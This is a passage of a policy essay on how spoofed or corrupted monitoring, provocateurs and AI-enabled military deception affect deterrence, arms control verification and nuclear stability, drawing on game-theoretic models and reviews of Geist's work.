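Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two competing manufacturers. Suppose, for example, that production is free and the price is 120 minus total output. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 60 units, because it knows the follower will then do best by making only 30. The leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900. The follower would like to announce that it will make 40 units whatever it sees, but nobody would believe it, because making 40 after the leader has made 60 would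 reduce the follower's earnings to 800.

Something similar can happen between armies. If a state sees that its rival has occupied a disputed hill, it has to fight or give way, so a rival that knows this may hurry to occupy the hill. If the state couldn't see the hill, the rival would have to worry that the state might send troops there too.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare two different games. He argues for comparing both situations within one larger game with incomplete information, and shows that a player can't then end up worse off if it alone gets better information. The example of the two manufacturers suggests why. A follower who watched in secret would see the leader make 40 units and would make 40 itself, as before. The follower loses only because the leader knows it is being watched. States can therefore take only limited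 comfort from Neyman's result, since everyone knows that the major powers have spy satellites, and treaty inspections are public by design.

*'I Don't Want to Know!'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples of contests in which information helps both players, only the player who receives it, or only the player who doesn't, and others in which it hurts both. A better-informed player can also do worse because he is less sure what his rival will do, according to *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020). The main exception is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A crisis between two states isn't zero-sum, because both would lose from a war that started by mistake.

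People seem to understand this when the situation is simple. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* reports laboratory experiments in which pairs of people could learn, at no cost, which of two games they were about to play, and each person found out whether their partner had chosen to learn it. The participants recognised that knowing which game it was could hurt them.

### How monitoring changes the host's behaviour

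The 5 percent chance of a violation in the first example also depends on the monitor. A host that knows its spoofing works has more reason to cheat. If this raises the chance from 5 to 20 percent, the chance of a violation after a clean reading from the spoofed monitor rises from 3 to 13 percent. O'Neill calls it "myopic thinking" to evaluate a monitor without asking how the other side will respond to it.

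In one model, a better monitor replaces a worse one. The old monitor catches 30 percent of violations and has a false alarm rate of 20 percent. The new one catches 76 percent and has a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The chance that the host cheats falls from 53 to 12 percent. But an alarm from the old monitor means a 63 percent chance of a violation, while one from the new monitor means only a 50 percent chance, because the observer now thinks the host is unlikely to cheat. That doubt is reasonable if the new monitor really is better. But if the host has secretly corrupted it, trusting the monitor gives the observer a reason to dismiss even the true alarms that get through.

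A better monitor can lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the new monitor's alarms are especially reliable, so the observer becomes more cautious about making accusations on weaker evidence. The host notices this caution, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. But false accusations become much rarer, and both sides still prefer the new monitor.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a detector checks messages for lies. Detectors designed mainly to catch lies encourage more honesty than those designed mainly to avoid false alarms. In some conditions, the liar benefits from an accurate detector. If these results carry over to arms control, a third party's fakes could do indirect harm. Operators tired of false alarms may make the monitor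 less sensitive, and a host that had been deterred from cheating may then try it.

Reliance on a monitor can also weaken other defences. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. For example, suppose a host gains 1 unit from cheating if nobody notices and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. The host no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of getting caught reaches 25 percent. If inspectors have an instrument that detects 90 percent of violations, they need to use it on only 28 percent of occasions to reach that level, compared with 56 percent if it detects 45 percent.

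If the host secretly halves the better instrument's hit rate while the inspectors keep to their lighter schedule, the chance of getting caught drops to about 12.5 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile. Inspectors who had always assumed the lower hit rate would have inspected twice as often and deterred the host. A government runs the same risk when it cuts troops or missile defences because its satellites show nothing alarming. It can stop trusting the satellites within a day, but it may need years to rebuild the forces.

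### A provocateur between two frightened leaders

A third party can push two states towards conflict without fooling either of them. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, use a model with two leaders, A and B, who each choose to act as a hawk or a dove. Acting as a hawk has a cost, c, which differs between leaders and which each keeps private. A hawk who faces a dove gains μ, and a dove who faces a hawk loses d. If p is the chance that the other leader is hawkish, a leader's net gain from being hawkish is

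μ − c + (d − μ) × p

If d is larger than μ, each leader's fear of being caught unprepared is stronger than his temptation to exploit a peaceful neighbour, so he becomes more hawkish the more hawkish he expects the other to be.

The model then adds a provocateur who wants A to be hawkish and knows A's private cost. He can only make a public statement or gesture, and both leaders know what he wants. He does so only when A would stay dovish if left alone but would turn hawkish out of fear. B therefore takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and usually turns hawkish too. A expects this, so A has good reason to be afraid.

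The table shows what the model predicts if μ is 2, d is 6 and private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. These values are only for illustration.

| | Chance that B acts as a hawk |
|---|---|
| There is no provocateur | 33% |
| There is one, but he stays silent | 35% |
| He provokes | 60% |

The provocateur does some harm even when he says nothing. B infers from his silence that A isn't one of the wavering leaders, who would otherwise have been peaceful. Overall, the chance that both leaders stay dovish falls from 44 to 36 percent.

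Baliga and Sjöström apply this to December 2001, when militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised for war. Pakistan's president, who had recently sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups, moved those troops to face India. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) notes that the attack achieved its sponsors' goals, which weren't those of the legitimate governments.

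A fake satellite image of missiles on the move could make rival leaders more hawkish if each expected the other to react to it, even when both governments' analysts recognised the forgery. Analysts might then be unable to prevent this just by telling their own leader that the image is fake.

Both leaders would gain from agreeing to ignore the provocateur, but it's hard for them to trust such an agreement. Even a leader who plans to attack wants the other to stand down, so an appeal for calm doesn't prove that the leader making it is peaceful. A leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran.

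In the model, provocation fails if μ is larger than d, because a leader who expects aggression then tends to back down. The provocateur also needs to know what A is thinking. If he guesses wrong, B may turn hawkish while A stays dovish, which is bad for the provocateur too. An ISI officer might know what Pakistan's government is thinking, but an anonymous forger of ship tracks probably wouldn't.

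### Geist's argument for uncertainty

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks corrupted monitoring may help to prevent nuclear war. Deterrence depends on forces that would survive a surprise attack, mainly submarines and missiles carried on trucks. A rival that knew where they all were might be tempted to destroy them first. Even a little uncertainty makes such an attack very risky. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent per launcher, at least one would still survive about 4 times in 10.

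Military planners have long hoped that computers would remove such uncertainty. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that AI was increasing it instead and that "technologies of misdirection are winning." Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains its two independent reasons why more sensors won't solve the problem.

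Monitoring data may be unreliable because of faulty sensors or deliberate deception. An analyst then needs a theory of which data to ignore, but can't derive it from the data, because any data used to build the theory could be unreliable too.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets bigger. Many arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of these out, but the work of fitting all the readings together can grow faster than computing power. Suppose a satellite spots 20 trucks on each of three days, and analysts want to match the sightings of each truck. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the first two days alone. Computers can solve the two-day problem without checking every possibility, but for three or more days nobody knows a method that is always fast. If the trucks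 move before the analysis is finished, the answer is useless for planning a strike.

Lin praises the book but points out two limits to this argument. It applies to the worst possible case, and commanders may face easier ones in practice. Computers can also often find an approximate answer with far less work, with a guaranteed limit on how far it is from the best one. But such guarantees usually depend on assumptions about the problem, and a host that knows these assumptions can try to break them. The host can also make an easy case harder, for example by adding decoy trucks for the software to match. Still, complexity theory does not guarantee that a particular host will create a case hard enough to defeat a particular system.

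Geist expects states to deceive each other's sensors and writes that they will have to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness." Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine fake signals, AI-generated images and objects that fool image recognition, such as the decoys and patches that armies and researchers have already tried. The aim is to create situations with several possible explanations, none of which the rival can confirm or rule out.

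Lin argues that the hider has a natural advantage because it knows its own submarines and launchers best. It can test its countermeasures against its own simulation of an attack, while the attacker has to guess what they are. Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), also from RAND, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

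### The case that AI will expose hidden forces

Several specialists expect the opposite. Lin's review cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former senior American arms control official, who worries that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, are making missile trucks and submarines vulnerable. James Johnson thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear missiles faster and cheaper.

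*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones could follow missile trucks continuously while software combined their reports with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of passing submarines. A state that feared losing its forces this way might feel pressure to use them first in a crisis.

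Horowitz gives reasons to doubt it. An attacker that finds a truck still has to pass its position to a weapon, and the truck can move before the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to find and hit all the trucks at once, across a large country, while their owner was trying to hide them. Underwater drones are small and have limited power, and radio hardly works under water, so they would struggle to follow a submarine and report on it. Many of these limits come from batteries and physics, which better AI alone won't change.

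Earlier predictions of complete visibility have a poor record. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, said that by 2025 it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. Mobile launchers are still hard to target. This supports Geist's argument, but only weakly, because the AI of 2026 is very different from anything the Air Force had for most of that period.

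A more serious challenge to Geist is that the two sides may not have equally good AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that such a gap could undermine the balance on which deterrence relies. Hiding, like finding, takes skill. A state that is far behind may not know what its rival's software can detect, and its simulations may wrongly show that its decoys work. Geist's argument is most convincing for rivals with similarly capable AI.

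### Whether the attacker notices the uncertainty

Uncertainty deters an attacker only if the attacker is aware of it. A leader whose screen shows 50 missile launchers, each marked with 99 percent confidence, may order a strike even if ten of them are dummies and ten real ones are somewhere else. Deterrence would then have failed even though the deception worked. Geist's theory therefore depends on whether people trust automated advice more than they should, a tendency called automation bias.

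Horowitz cites a well-known 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid overlooked events that the computer failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Spoofing and fakes are meant to cause these same two errors, and people made them here even though nobody was trying to corrupt the aid. But the experiment didn't involve military decisions, and people with years of training might behave differently.

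In the most famous military case, however, the officer overruled the system. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz worries that an officer in Petrov's position would be less likely to overrule an AI system with a reputation for accuracy. That's plausible, but Petrov is a single case, and nobody knows how many of his colleagues would have done the same.

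People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz expects confidence in a new military technology to be too high at first, then too low after some failures, even as the technology improves. An enemy might encourage either mistake, by hiding its spoofing while trust is high or by staging false alarms to destroy it.

Horowitz argues that militaries have strong reasons to prevent automation bias, since they want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons. He also thinks that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles how AI will affect nuclear stability, but predicts that states confident their forces would survive a first strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. States without this confidence have the most reason to rely on fast automated warning, and would suffer most if someone corrupted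 it.

### Why confusion makes reassurance harder

Even if deception keeps missiles safe, it can make peaceful relations harder. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance. The rival must believe it won't be punished if it behaves. Deterrence is more likely to fail when states are uncertain about or misread each other, so AI that gave them a more accurate picture would help. A state that hides its missiles by feeding false signals to its rival's sensors also makes its peaceful intentions harder to see.

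Decoys cause a similar problem in arms control. A dummy launcher that draws fire away from a real one also spoils the rival's count of launchers, and from a distance it's hard to tell a state protecting a legal force from one hiding an illegal force. O'Neill lists an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting so much of its missile test data that it impeded verification. The dispute was partly about what "impede" meant. Insight Turkey criticises Geist for making no specific recommendations on arms control or crisis management.

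More accurate monitoring isn't a simple remedy, because analysis that catches more violations also lets inspectors infer more legitimate secrets, such as warhead designs. War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. If the two sides restrict inspections to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand still more checks.

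States can sometimes allow treaty verification without weakening deterrence. Deterrence requires the exact positions of launchers to stay secret in a crisis, but a treaty usually requires an accurate count, which inspectors can make at a base without learning where the launchers will be next week. This works only if the host keeps its decoys and false signals away from whatever the inspectors are counting. It doesn't work for agreements that restrict location, such as a ban on troops near a border.

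### The conditions for each position

| Position | It holds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptible monitoring is still better than none | The state allows for manipulation when it reads the monitor, and rivals can't exploit the fact that it is watching | The state trusts the old error rates and gives up defences or attacks because of them |
| A provocateur can turn two states against each other | Each fears being caught unprepared, and he knows which leader is wavering | Leaders back down when they expect aggression, or he misjudges them |
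| Uncertainty preserves nuclear deterrence | Both sides can hide enough forces, and each knows that its picture of the other is incomplete | One side is far ahead in AI, or wrongly believes that it has found everything |
| AI will expose hidden forces | One side can track nearly all of them at once and strike before they move | Physical limits or good deception leave even a few unaccounted for |
| Confusion blocks arms control | The deception affects whatever the treaty limits | Inspectors can count weapons without learning where they will be in a crisis |

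More than one of these can be true of the same two states. Fake launchers might protect a country's missiles from a first strike, wreck a treaty limiting their number, and give a third party an easy way to start a scare.

The first and third positions depend heavily on whether the state's own forces could survive a surprise attack. If they could, the state has time to check its readings, and even heavy spoofing does it little harm. A corruptible monitor can be worse than none when the forces are vulnerable. But switching it off would leave the state just as exposed to a surprise attack, so it would gain more from making its forces harder to destroy.
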